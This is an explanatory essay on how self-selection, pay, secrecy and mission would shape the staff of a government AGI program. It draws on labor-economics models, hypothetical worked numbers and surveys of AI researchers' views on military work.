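# Who would join a government AGI program, and how that would shape its values and risk-taking

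## What a state AGI program would be and who could staff it

A state AGI program is a government-owned or government-directed effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. There is no program of the size advocates propose, but in the United States a congressional commission and several writers have called for one. They have argued mostly about security, speed and who would hold the power, and much less about the people who would staff it.

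Those people would have considerable influence over how careful the program was. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a policy researcher, points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) that the technical teams who work directly with the models would be the first to know of a new danger. She therefore wants technical staff to be able to trigger an emergency pause and to lodge formal dissent. Both measures depend on someone inside the program thinking the danger is serious enough to use them.

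A state AGI program would be small relative to the field of AI research, so its staff might not think as AI researchers in general do. In *The Project*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects a core team of a few hundred. People whose views are unusual in the field could fill every post on a team of that size, so long as they accept offers more often than other researchers.

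Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose one researcher in five mainly wants to beat China to powerful AI, and 30 percent of them would accept an offer, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. Out of 1,000 researchers, 60 from the first group and 40 from the second would join, so a view held by 20 percent of the field would be held by 60 percent of the staff. In general, if a share p of the field holds a view, and its holders accept at rate a while others accept at rate b, then the share among recruits is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). Only the ratio of a to b affects the mix, so doubling both rates would double the headcount without changing it. A survey of the whole field gives only p. If unusually cautious researchers were more likely to accept, they would be overrepresented instead. The formula therefore doesn't show which way the staff would differ from the field, but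 it is a reason not to assume that they would resemble it.

### Forms a program could take

Definitions of AGI vary in strictness. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, defined it as systems that match or exceed people in every cognitive domain and can outdo the sharpest minds at any task. Hastings-Woodhouse also requires parity with people in all cognitive areas. "Most intellectual work" is a looser standard, and it suits a question about staffing because a government would have to recruit long before anyone agreed that the stricter definition had been met. Aschenbrenner uses "superintelligence" for the next stage, AI much smarter than humans.

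A government could found its own laboratory to build AGI. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, which had a secret site, military leadership and one goal. The government would have to recruit every researcher from a university or company that wanted to keep them.

The government could also take over a company that already has the researchers. Ackerman (2026) argues for this in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, saying that such a dangerous technology cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. But public ownership does not necessarily create a public laboratory. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 percent federal stake in the major AI companies, a portfolio worth about $7 trillion, as Cameron (2026) describes in the critical essay *Silicon Valley Socialism*. That stake would not by itself put officials in charge of research or change anyone's employer.

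Finally, company teams could stay where they are, at least on paper, and work under state direction. Aschenbrenner thinks this is the most likely arrangement. He compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and imagines the labs "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) agreeing to a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. He concedes that this would give private companies a far larger role than they have ever had with weapons of mass destruction, since companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to hold a finished one.

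Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the Defense Production Act could lead to a similar result. The Act lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and control the distribution of essential materials. A president who used it to direct computing power to one project could, in effect, ban advanced training runs everywhere else without nationalizing anything. She notes that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without support from Congress or the courts. The Act's contracting power also doesn't cover employment contracts, so the government could bind a company while its researchers remained free to resign. A program that built a new laboratory would have to recruit each researcher, whereas one that took over a company would begin with people who had signed up for something else and had to decide whether to stay.

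### Who has proposed one, and what critics reply

The best-known official proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in November 2024. The commission's job, according to its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024), is to report on what trade and economic ties with China mean for national security, so it naturally sees AGI as a contest with China. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Six of the report's 32 recommendations concerned competition in emerging technology, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The commission stressed partnership with private companies, which is a little at odds with the Manhattan Project comparison and leaves open who would employ the researchers.

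Aschenbrenner had made a fuller case some months earlier. He mainly forecasts that once officials grasp what AI can do, they will not leave it to startups, and that some form of government project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. He also thinks this would be the least bad outcome. He argues that only the state could stop Chinese spies from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system and amount to a copy of it, and that only the state has a chain of command fit for such a powerful weapon. He adds that competing private labs might rush through the most dangerous stage, whereas a government with a clear lead could slow down. He admits that he is not confident a government project would be competent, though much of his argument depends on it doing better than private labs.

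Critics differ in how much of this case they reject. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept the idea of a huge national program but reject the Manhattan Project as its model. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, so neither is hostile to defense work. They argue that secret, centralized development would concentrate power and feed public suspicion, and that it could provoke a race the United States might lose. In their view, the race would depend on energy and construction, where China is strong, and they cite its plan for 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035. They would copy the Apollo program instead, with civilian leadership, open work and a long list of peaceful uses. The choice between the two models has little to do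 with cost, since Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took about 0.4 percent of national output a year, or some $100 billion at today's scale.

Adam Thierer opposes a state AGI program altogether in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He writes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs, and he sees AI as the latest case. Hastings-Woodhouse worries that a careless project could leave national security worse off than no project would, but she takes no side on whether centralization is wise or likely.

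A program's founding argument is also its recruiting pitch, so these disputes affect staffing, though the disputants mostly don't discuss this. Someone who would move to a guarded site to beat China might have no interest in an open program for medicine and schools, and the reverse seems at least as likely. This is an inference, since nobody has run the two programs side by side, but it means that the choice between Manhattan and Apollo would partly determine who joins.

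### What exists in late 2026

The Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort that the White House announced in November 2025, aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. It is one of two federal efforts that might look like the start of a state AGI program, but its declared purpose is to apply AI to science, not to build AGI. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), its leader, Under Secretary for Science Darío Gil, disputed reports that his office was diverting other research money to it.

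President Trump named the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, at the head. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it is a task force that coordinates federal work on AI and reports to the president and his chief of staff. The name overstates what the force does, because Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new word for AI in general, and an executive order of September 29 requires agencies to do the same. At its launch the force had no budget, no statutory authority and no place in the structure of government, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). One of its four leaders is Scott Kupor, the director of the federal personnel office, which also runs Tech Force, a drive to hire technologists into agencies.

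The force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period, ending around February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Public reporting through early December shows no budget or statute for the force. In a December 1 opinion piece that RealClearPolitics listed as *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026), Frances Townsend still described the force as new and urged the White House to use it.

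Washington's dealings with the companies are looser still, and far from state direction. Just before the force took shape, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed a one-page safety accord with no penalties or timeline, Stan notes, and Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that the atomic bomb began in much the same way. The government formed a uranium committee after Einstein's 1939 letter, gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000, and launched a full-scale effort only in December 1941. The comparison shows that a weak committee can come before a large program, though many weak committees lead to nothing.

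### Four kinds of candidate

Because there are no staff to study, we can start with four simplified types of candidate. A security hawk wants above all to beat a rival state to powerful AI. A patriot wants to serve the country and has no fixed view on whether it should race a rival. A safety idealist believes the technology is dangerous and hopes to make it safer from inside. The fourth type has a weak outside option, meaning that their best alternative job, counting pay, freedom and status, is not much better than the government's offer. The program's purpose may matter little to this candidate.

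The first three all have what economists call mission motivation, which means they value an organization's purpose apart from pay. But they value different missions, so they would react differently to a change in policy. If the president signed a treaty with China to slow down, a hawk might resign and a safety idealist might be delighted. A patriot would probably stay with or without the treaty. Someone with a weak outside option would leave when a better job turned up, whatever the policy was.

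Real people have mixed motives. Aschenbrenner, for example, is a hawk, a patriot and a safety idealist. He wants to win the race against authoritarian states, calls service in the project a duty to the free world, and argues that a lead over China would give researchers time to solve safety problems. He also acknowledges that a secure facility would lack the comforts of a researcher's present life. The more comfortable a researcher's outside option is, the more the mission would have to make up for giving it up.

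The types also don't determine how a person handles risk, partly because the word covers two traits that need not go together. Personal risk aversion is reluctance to gamble with one's own income, job or career. Catastrophic-risk tolerance is the chance of large-scale harm to others that a person would accept for the program's goals. Somebody might choose a federal salary because it is steady and still accept a 5 percent chance of disaster to stay ahead of China.

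### How a workforce gets its makeup

Self-selection is the sorting that results when people decide whether to apply, accept, stay or leave. A researcher who doesn't apply because the job means working in a sealed room for classified material has selected herself out. Screening is the employer's choice among applicants, including security vetting and citizenship rules. It can exclude an eager and gifted applicant who lacks the required citizenship, regardless of his values.

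Working in an organization can also change people's values or habits after they join, a process called socialization. For example, an engineer might join to work on safety, hear two years of briefings about Chinese progress, and come to see every delay as helping China. Changes like this can make a program more hawkish even if its staff stay the same.

Attrition changes the program's makeup when some kinds of people leave faster than others. It overlaps with self-selection, since most people who leave choose to, but it affects people the program has already hired and trained. In the invented program with 60 hawks and 40 others, suppose 10 percent of the hawks and 25 percent of the others leave each year, and nobody joins or changes their views. After three years, about 44 hawks and 17 others remain, and the hawks' share has risen from 60 to 72 percent.

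If the staff of a state program were strikingly hawkish, that alone would not show which of these processes was responsible. The processes call for very different remedies. A better offer might attract people who would otherwise never apply, but it would do little about a culture that changes them once they arrive. To tell the processes apart, a researcher would need to know who declined to apply, whom the vetting turned away, and what the people who left believed when they joined and when they left. A secret program would probably not publish any of this.

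## How pay, purpose and restrictions sort candidates

Economists have modeled self-selection since 1951. Their models are useful even though a state AGI program has no staff yet, because they start from each candidate's choice. Someone with an offer from the program would consider how its pay compares with what she could earn elsewhere, how much she cares about its purpose, and what she would have to give up, such as publishing her work. Labor economists have modeled pay, restrictions and purpose separately, and combining these models gives a simple rule for who accepts. The rule can show how the sorting would work, but not how many hawks or safety idealists there are.

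### Choosing by comparative advantage

The economist Andrew Roy imagined a society in which people live by hunting or fishing. Everyone has some skill at both but can use only one, and each person takes up whichever pays them more. *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model* (Autor, 2026) explains that people in such a society choose by comparative advantage. Their choice depends on how much better they are at one job than at the other, not on how they rank against everyone else, so even the best fisherman will hunt if hunting pays him more.

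Suppose Ana could earn 100 at a company and 90 in government, while Ben could earn 60 at a company and 70 in government. If pay reflects skill, Ana would be the better government researcher, but only Ben applies. A person's pay in job j is μ_j + ε_j, where μ_j is what the average person would earn there and ε_j is how far this person's pay would be above or below that average. (Autor works with the logarithm of pay.) The person takes job 1 rather than job 0 if their personal advantage in job 1, ε₁ − ε₀, is greater than the extra amount job 0 pays on average, μ₀ − μ₁.

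Whether an employer gets people of above-average skill depends on how closely skill at government work correlates with skill at company work, and on how steeply each employer's pay rises with skill. Suppose government pay is only half as spread out as company pay. If the correlation is above 0.5, the government will tend to get people who are below average at government work, because the most able people gain most from working where skill earns more. If the correlation is lower, both employers can get people who are better than average at their own kind of work. Autor shows that the only impossible result is for both to get people who are worse than average at it.

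Hotz (2011), in *The Roy Model of Self-Selection*, presents the version of the model that George Borjas built in 1987 to study immigration. Borjas added a cost of moving, so a worker migrates only if the gain in earnings exceeds that cost. Moving to a guarded site would impose a similar cost. Hotz also stresses a warning from Roy's original paper that the gap in average earnings between two groups isn't what any one person would gain by switching, because people chose the group that suited them.

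*How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) put the pay gap between academic and industrial scientists at 28 percent, or 13 percent after accounting for self-selection and personal characteristics. The gap between average salaries in government and at AI companies would likewise be a poor measure of what a particular recruit would give up, because those most willing to join may have less to lose than the averages suggest.

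### Putting up with restrictions

Roy's hunters and fishermen care only about earnings. But Adam Smith had already observed that public hangmen earned extra for a job most people would hate. Economists call this extra pay a compensating differential. *Equalizing wage differentials* (Williams 2015) sets out the modern theory, which Sherwin Rosen developed in 1974 and later simplified.

In Rosen's simple case, some jobs are clean and others are dirty, and workers are equally productive but mind dirt to different degrees. A worker takes a dirty job if the extra pay is more than they would need to put up with the dirt. If we replace dirt with secrecy, the people who end up in a restricted job are the ones who mind the restrictions least. Suppose three researchers would want 1, 3 and 6 units of extra pay to work in a sealed facility. A premium of 4 attracts the first two, who would want 2 units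 on average, compared with 3.3 for all three.

Employers sort themselves too. In Rosen's model, the firms that offer dirty jobs are those that would have to spend the most to clean them up. Similarly, a program that had to keep foreign spies away from its model weights would find it very hard to relax its secrecy rules, so the employer with the strictest rules would tend to hire the people least bothered by them.

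Wage evidence for the theory is mixed. Williams describes an early test by Robert Lucas, who found that repetitive jobs paid more, as the theory predicts, but that physically demanding jobs generally paid less. One likely reason is that able people use some of their earning power to get pleasant jobs, which then appear well paid because of who holds them. Later studies that followed the same workers over time dealt with part of this problem, but Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, writes that they revealed other biases and that the credibility of estimates is still a problem.

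*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) controls for differences in ability by comparing the salaries that different employers offered to the same postdoctoral biologist. This was possible because many of these biologists get several job offers before accepting one. Employers that let researchers pursue and publish their own agenda offered less. The result depended on comparing offers to the same person, which suggests that a simple comparison between firms would have hidden it.

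The makeup of a secret program depends most on how much individuals differ in the value they place on publishing, and the evidence on this is more direct. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at firms that differed only in how much they let people publish. The answers varied widely. A significant share cared little about publishing, and some seemed to regard it as a burden. Sauermann and Roach conclude that a firm could keep its results secret without paying much for it if it attracted people who don't mind. Stronger scientists asked for more, however, so a firm that saved money this way might also get weaker researchers.

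These scientists were answering hypothetical questions, and a ban on publishing is mild compared with the restrictions at a classified site. Still, the study shows that the same restriction can be a serious loss to one researcher and a relief to another. People also seem to sort by such tastes before an employer has had much chance to change them. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that PhD students who wanted to work in industry already had a weaker taste for academic science, and cared more about salary, than those who wanted academic careers. The same pattern may well extend beyond science. *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States* (Maestas, Mullen and colleagues, 2023) found that working conditions significantly affect which jobs American workers choose, and that preferences for them differ across demographic groups and wage levels.

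A state AGI program would probably both impose restrictions and pay less. In Rosen's model, only people who liked the restrictions would take such a job, so the program would need some other attraction to recruit anyone else.

### Working for a purpose

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) studies employers that have a mission and workers who care about it, such as doctors who want to save lives and soldiers who want to defend their country. The model has one employer, one worker and a project that succeeds or fails. The worker's effort, e, is the probability of success, and the worker's disutility from that effort is e²/2. Because the employer can't observe effort, it pays a fixed wage plus a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. The worker also gets satisfaction, θ, from success, which is large if worker and employer have the same mission, smaller if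 their missions differ, and zero if the worker cares only about money.

The worker picks the effort that maximizes e(b + θ) − e²/2, which is e = b + θ. A unit of satisfaction (θ) therefore produces as much effort as a unit of bonus (b), but costs the employer nothing. When the worker has a poor outside option, the employer's best bonus is half the difference between its gain from success and θ, or zero if θ exceeds that gain. If success is worth 0.6 to the employer, a worker who shares its mission (θ = 0.3) gets a bonus of 0.15 and supplies effort of 0.45, while a worker with a different mission (θ = 0.1) gets a bonus of 0.25 and supplies effort of 0.35.

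If a worker has a good outside option, the bonus and satisfaction together must be enough to persuade them to turn it down. If that takes a total of 0.6, the first worker needs a bonus of 0.3 and the second needs 0.5. Shared purpose lets an employer pay less than the market rate, but Besley and Ghatak predict that when private employers become more productive and bid up pay, mission-driven employers will eventually have to offer more too. That is a problem for a government that wants to hire people whom AI companies also want.

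Their model also explains why employers with different missions would attract different workers. An employer and worker who share a mission produce more together than a mismatched pair, so they can always strike a deal that leaves both better off. Besley and Ghatak mostly contrast mission-driven employers with profit-driven ones, though they acknowledge that private firms often adopt missions. AI companies have missions too. A safety idealist who believes her current employer is careful would be giving up one mission for another, so the state program's mission would attract her only to the extent that she values it more than her employer's.

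Elections can also replace the person who sets a public employer's mission. Besley and Ghatak think this helps explain why morale falls when governments reorganize public bodies, because the staff signed up for the old purpose and it takes time for people who prefer the new one to replace them. They cite Britain under Margaret Thatcher, when efforts to change the public sector's mission reduced motivation. Because unemployment was high, this had little effect on pay incentives until private wages rose in the 1990s. AI researchers with good outside offers could leave much sooner, so if a new president told the program to slow down, it could lose its hawks well before it gained many safety idealists.

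Leaders can also adjust the mission to suit the people they want. In one extension of the model, employer and worker can write the mission into their contract, and the best choice lies halfway between their ideals. The worker then needs a smaller bonus and puts in more effort. A state program could appeal to safety idealists in this way by committing to strict testing. But the result assumes that the commitment is binding, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether a classified program was keeping its promise.

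Some evidence from other sectors fits the model. Besley and Ghatak cite studies of American hospitals in which for-profit hospitals relied more on performance bonuses for managers than nonprofit ones did. Barigozzi and Burani note that workers are well documented to earn less in public firms than in private ones, and less in nonprofits than in for-profit firms. Lower pay alone doesn't prove that purpose compensates for it, since the sorting by skill that Roy described could produce the same gap. Field experiments that vary the advertised salary can better separate the two explanations.

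### An acceptance rule and a thousand candidates

These models fit together in a single comparison. If a candidate joins, she gets the government's pay plus the value she places on the mission, M, minus the cost to her of the restrictions, R. If she declines, she gets her outside pay. Let L be the pay she would lose by joining. She accepts when

M > L + R.

*Nonparametric Identification and Estimation in a Generalized Roy Model* also adds a non-monetary value to each of Roy's options, and shows that economists can estimate it from data on pay and choices under fairly mild assumptions. But it estimates a value common to everyone who considers an option, while the makeup of a state program would depend on how M, L and R differ among candidates.

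A hypothetical pool of 1,000 researchers illustrates this sorting. It contains 100 security hawks, 250 patriots, 150 safety idealists, 100 people with weak outside options and 400 career-minded people with strong ones. The value people place on the mission is spread evenly within each group, from 0 to a maximum of 16 for hawks, 12 for safety idealists, 10 for patriots and 4 for the other two groups. Joining means a pay loss of 1 for people with weak outside options and 6 for everyone else, and the restrictions are a further loss of 2 for everyone. The units are arbitrary.

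Most candidates therefore need a mission value above 8 to accept. Half the hawks, a fifth of the patriots and a third of the safety idealists have one, which yields 50 recruits from each group. None of the 400 career-minded people accept, since their mission value never exceeds 4. Those with weak outside options need only 3, and a quarter of them, or 25, accept. Hawks make up 29 percent of the program's 175 recruits, compared with 10 percent of the pool.

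If the program raises pay so that most recruits lose 3 and those with weak options lose nothing, the bar falls to 5 for most people and to 2 for those with weak options. The staff nearly doubles to 331, and the hawks' share falls to 21 percent even though more hawks join than before.

In the final case, pay is back at its original level, but safety idealists don't trust the program to act on their warnings, which lowers the job's value to them by a further 3. Their bar rises to 11, and only about 12 or 13 of the 150 accept. Their share of the staff falls from 29 percent to 9 percent, while the hawks' share rises to 36 percent even though no additional hawks join.

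| | Pool | Original offer | Smaller pay loss | Original offer plus distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security hawks | 10% | 29% | 21% | 36% |
| Patriots | 25% | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Safety idealists | 15% | 29% | 26% | 9% |
| Career-minded, strong options | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weak outside options | 10% | 14% | 15% | 18% |
| Number of people | 1,000 | 175 | 331 | 138 |
| Average mission value | 4.0 | 9.4 | 7.7 | 9.3 |

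A deterrent changes the mix of candidates only if it puts off some groups more than others. Distrust does this because only safety idealists feel it. Low pay does it too, even though hawks, patriots and safety idealists all lose the same 6 under the original offer and the same 3 under the better one. Going from the better offer to the original would drive away 60 percent of the patriots who would have joined, 43 percent of the safety idealists and only 27 percent of the hawks. Patriots are closest to the threshold for joining, so the same loss puts off a larger share of them.

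Drawbacks that affect every candidate leave a more committed staff, because people who value the mission less are more likely to decline. Average mission value is 4.0 in the pool, 7.7 among recruits who take the better-paid offer and 9.4 among those who take the original one. If the program matched everyone's outside pay, about 660 people would join, including 200 of the career-minded, and the average would be only 5.5. Hawks would then be 13 percent of the staff, close to their share of the field. Distrust of the program, which affects only the safety idealists, slightly lowers the staff average. The few who join despite it are the most devoted recruits, but many others like them stay away.

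In the model, "committed" means only that people care a lot about whatever drew them to the program. A hawk with a mission value of 15, for example, is committed to winning. Low pay would filter out people who just wanted a good job, and some of them might have been the least upset by a decision to pause.

Restrictions can also change which members of a group join. Suppose half the safety idealists don't mind secrecy, while for the other half it lowers the job's value by 4, twice what the example assumed. Under the original offer 50 safety idealists still join, but about 37 now come from the half that doesn't mind. The program would lose most of those who care about openness, and a head count wouldn't show it. This variation seems more realistic than a uniform reduction of 2, given how widely scientists differed in the price they put on publishing.

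### How much depends on the assumptions

The pool's makeup is a guess, and only surveys of researchers' motives could improve on it. The even spread of mission values within each group is just as arbitrary, and it affects the results. If the hawks' values lay between 6 and 10 instead of between 0 and 16, their average would still be 8 and 50 of them would still take the original offer. But all 100 would take the better-paid one, so higher pay would barely reduce their share, from 29 to 28 percent. By contrast, Honore and Heckman (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, found that most of the main implications of Roy's own model hold for a broad family of distributions, not just the bell curve he assumed. For the thousand candidates, the percentages depend on the spread of values, but the general lesson about commitment would hold for almost any spread.

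Treating people as fixed types is convenient but somewhat false. Besley and Ghatak also take each worker's motivation as given, mentioning only in passing that an employer might shape it through socialization. Motives also change with circumstances. Sauermann and Roach point out that some scientists accept lower pay to publish because they believe in open science, while others do it to build a reputation, and that those seeking a reputation may later want higher pay or leave. A career-minded researcher might likewise treat two years in a state program as an investment. If the experience raised her later salary, her true pay loss would be much smaller than the gap in her first year, though secrecy would leave her with little to show a new employer. This could matter a great deal because the career-minded are the largest group in the pool. If just a quarter of them joined, they would outnumber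 the hawks on the staff by two to one.

Rosen's theory assumes that workers know what they are accepting, but scientists often don't. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, summarizes an argument that people decide to train as scientists with little information, because training takes years, job prospects are hard to predict, and newcomers often know little about how recent graduates have fared. A classified program would be even harder to judge from outside. Some candidates would expect too much of it and others too little, but those who overrated the mission or underrated the restrictions would be more likely to accept, so the staff would include a disproportionate number of people likely to be disappointed.

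In the example, suppose the restrictions turn out to be a burden of 5 when candidates had expected 2. The original 175 still accept, but 131 of them would have declined had they known. If all of those leave, 44 people remain, and 71 percent of them are hawks. The program would have had the same staff if it had described the restrictions honestly from the start. Understating the restrictions delays the sorting, and the program trains about four people for every one it keeps. If leaving were difficult, for instance because people's old jobs were gone, the sorting might stall partway, and the program would have many people who regretted joining.

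The model also gives everyone in a similar position the same deal, whereas a real program could make different offers to different people. The pay rise in the example already varies somewhat, since it is worth 3 to most recruits but only 1 to those with weak outside options. A flat rise of 3 would bring in all 100 people with weak options. They would make up 26 percent of the staff, and hawks would fall to 18 percent. A program could therefore reduce the share of hawks with a general pay rise, but many of the newcomers would be people with weak outside options.

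A more precise remedy would be to change the terms for the group the program is losing. If it exempted safety researchers from the restrictions, as far as security allowed, 75 safety idealists would take the original offer instead of 50. They would then make up 38 percent of the staff, and the hawks' share would fall to 25 percent. Extra pay for safety idealists could in theory offset their distrust in the same way, but in practice anyone who wanted the money could claim to be one. Besley and Ghatak avoid this problem by assuming that employers can see perfectly what each worker cares about.

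Prendergast (2007) gives a reason to doubt that self-selection would bring an employer the staff it wants. In his model of bureaucrats who care about their work, those who choose to join tend to be the people the employer would most like to have and the people it would least like to have, because both groups have strong feelings about what the organization does. A state AGI program might attract both people who are eager to speed it up and people who are eager to slow it down. Which group its leaders would consider undesirable depends on their own views.

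## What AI professionals say and do about government and military work

How much a program's purpose would affect who applies depends on how AI researchers feel about working for the state. Between 2019 and 2021, three research teams surveyed AI researchers and other technical workers about military uses of AI and Pentagon-funded projects. They did not ask about jobs in a state AGI program, so their findings apply to one only by analogy. The surveys are also dated, because all three were finished before ChatGPT appeared and before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The employee letters and resignations of 2026 are more recent evidence, but they come from people who chose to speak up.

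### Willing, depending on the work

The survey that comes closest to covering recruitment is *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The title quotes two respondents, one on why to work for the Department of Defense and one on why not to. In spring 2020, CSET emailed about 4,000 people who listed AI skills on LinkedIn and worked for AI companies in six American metropolitan areas, and 160 responded. Most respondents worked for companies with more than 10,000 employees, and 81 percent of those who gave their citizenship were American.

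Of the AI professionals CSET surveyed, 38 percent were positive about working on an AI project funded by the department, 39 percent were neutral and 24 percent were negative. Few chose the extreme answers, and more were extremely positive than extremely negative. For a program with a small staff, though, the average view matters less than who the enthusiasts are.

Willingness varied with the kind of work. Aiken and colleagues asked each respondent about one of five hypothetical contracts that their employer might bid for. Of those asked about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86 percent were willing to work on the contract, compared with 42 percent of those asked about helping American soldiers fight. The battlefield project was fairly mild, since it involved augmented-reality headsets rather than weapons that choose their own targets. Working with allies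 instead of for the United States alone made no significant difference. Across all five contracts, 64 percent were willing.

The percentages represent only 18 of the 21 people who saw the American disaster-relief contract and 8 of the 19 who saw the American battlefield one. The 95 percent confidence intervals are therefore wide, at about 65 to 95 percent for disaster relief and about 23 to 64 percent for the battlefield. The purpose of the work evidently mattered to these respondents, but the gap could be much smaller or larger than 44 points.

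The other two teams surveyed more people. RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* covers software engineers who work in Silicon Valley, work at defense contractors, or graduated from leading computer science departments. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) covers people who had published at two of the top AI conferences, many of them based outside the United States.

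| | Aiken and colleagues | RAND | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | March to May 2020 | December 2020 to April 2021 | September to October 2019 |
| Responses | 160 | 1,178 | 524 |
| Response rate | 4% | 1.1% | 17% |
| Typical question | Would you work on this? | Are you comfortable with this use? | Should other researchers work on this? |

Respondents to these two surveys objected most strongly to machines that kill without human control. According to a later comparison by CSET, 71 percent of respondents to RAND's survey were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force unsupervised, while a large majority were comfortable with uses such as disaster assistance and auditing. Zhang and colleagues found that 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers' working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 percent for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6 percent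 for military logistics.

AGI would not fit neatly into any of these categories, because the same system could schedule supply trucks, watch a population or choose targets. Candidates would have to guess how the government planned to use it, and their guesses would depend partly on how much they trusted the government. AI researchers trust the US military less than the public does. On a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal), researchers working in the United States gave the military an average of 0.73 for shaping AI in the public interest, while the American public gave it 1.56. Researchers who would be comfortable in a military-run program may therefore be unusual in their field, even if they are fairly typical of Americans in general.

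### What draws the willing

Aiken and colleagues asked which changes would make people more willing to take on Pentagon-funded work. Among those who already felt positive about such work, 40 percent (about 21 of 53) chose a greater threat from foreign adversaries, compared with only 9 percent (3 of 33) of those who felt negative. Positive respondents outnumbered negative ones by 1.6 to 1 in the sample, but by 7 to 1 among those who would be more willing if the threat grew.

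Projects without a combat use, by contrast, appealed more to the negative group. They would raise willingness for 45 percent of that group (about 15 people) and 25 percent of the positive group (about 13). A recruiter who talked mainly about China would probably attract more of the people who were already well disposed to the Pentagon, while offering civilian work would also reach some of its critics. Aiken and colleagues measured stated interest and did not track who took a job, but their results support the idea that a program's founding argument would affect who joined.

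Half of the positive group found advancing the department's mission a personally compelling benefit of the work, and nobody in the negative group did. Civic duty was the only listed benefit on which the two groups didn't differ significantly. Only 17 negative respondents answered that question, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Still, the result suggests that patriots and security hawks might respond to different appeals. Some people who feel a duty to their country may dislike what its military does, and an appeal to duty might persuade them when an appeal to the department's mission would not.

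The chance to influence the department appealed to just under half of all respondents, especially to those who already felt positive. A safety idealist would join a state program for roughly the same reason. If the pattern held there, most of those hoping to improve the program from inside would already think fairly well of the government, and its harshest critics would stay away.

The two groups also had different complaints. Discomfort with how the department would use the technology was by far the negative group's main objection. The positive group complained more often about thin resources and security clearance rules. Clearance rules troubled only one person in the negative group (6 percent), since people who object to the work itself have little reason to worry about the paperwork. Faster clearances would therefore mostly attract more people like those already interested, and might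 double the number of applicants without making their views more varied.

Interesting problems topped the list of benefits, ahead of access to unusual data and computing power. A state program with the most advanced models could therefore attract people who cared little about its mission. In 2020 the respondents were imagining things like military drones and large datasets. A government recruiter today would have to compete with companies that already offer some of the most interesting problems in the field.

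### Experience and political trust

People who had worked on a Pentagon-funded project, or for an employer that had one, were more positive than others. So were people who knew more about the Pentagon and people who trusted the government. Positive views might have led people to take defense work, defense work might have changed their views, or both. A survey that questions people only once can't show which.

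Aiken and colleagues also looked up which respondents' employers had held Pentagon contracts since 2015, and found no difference in views between people who worked for those companies and people who didn't. Views differed only when people reported the connection themselves. Contracts may have affected only the people who knew about them or worked on them. People who like the department may also be more willing to mention their connection to it.

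RAND's comparison of defense contractors with Silicon Valley shows sorting by background more directly. Almost 20 percent of the engineers at defense contractors had served in the armed forces, compared with less than 2 percent in Silicon Valley (Edwards, 2022, *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*). Some of that gap is probably due to engineers' choices, and some is probably due to screening, because contractors need staff with security clearances and veterans often already have them.

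The same groups largely agreed about foreign threats. In each of them, more than 75 percent regarded China and Russia as serious threats, and nearly 90 percent of all participants thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies. This finding and the CSET result, where a foreign threat influenced supporters far more than critics, could both hold if many people believe China is dangerous but don't want to spend their careers on the problem. In that case, counting everyone worried about China would greatly overestimate the number of security hawks a program could hire.

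Political trust can also change quickly. One respondent to the CSET survey wrote that a more trustworthy and transparent administration would make them more willing to help. A program could lose some potential recruits and gain others after an election, even if the job stayed the same.

### What a low response rate can hide

Most people the three teams contacted never answered. If people with positive views of Pentagon work were twice as likely as everyone else to reply to the CSET survey, their true share among the 4,000 would be about 23 percent instead of 38. If they were half as likely, it would be about 55 percent.

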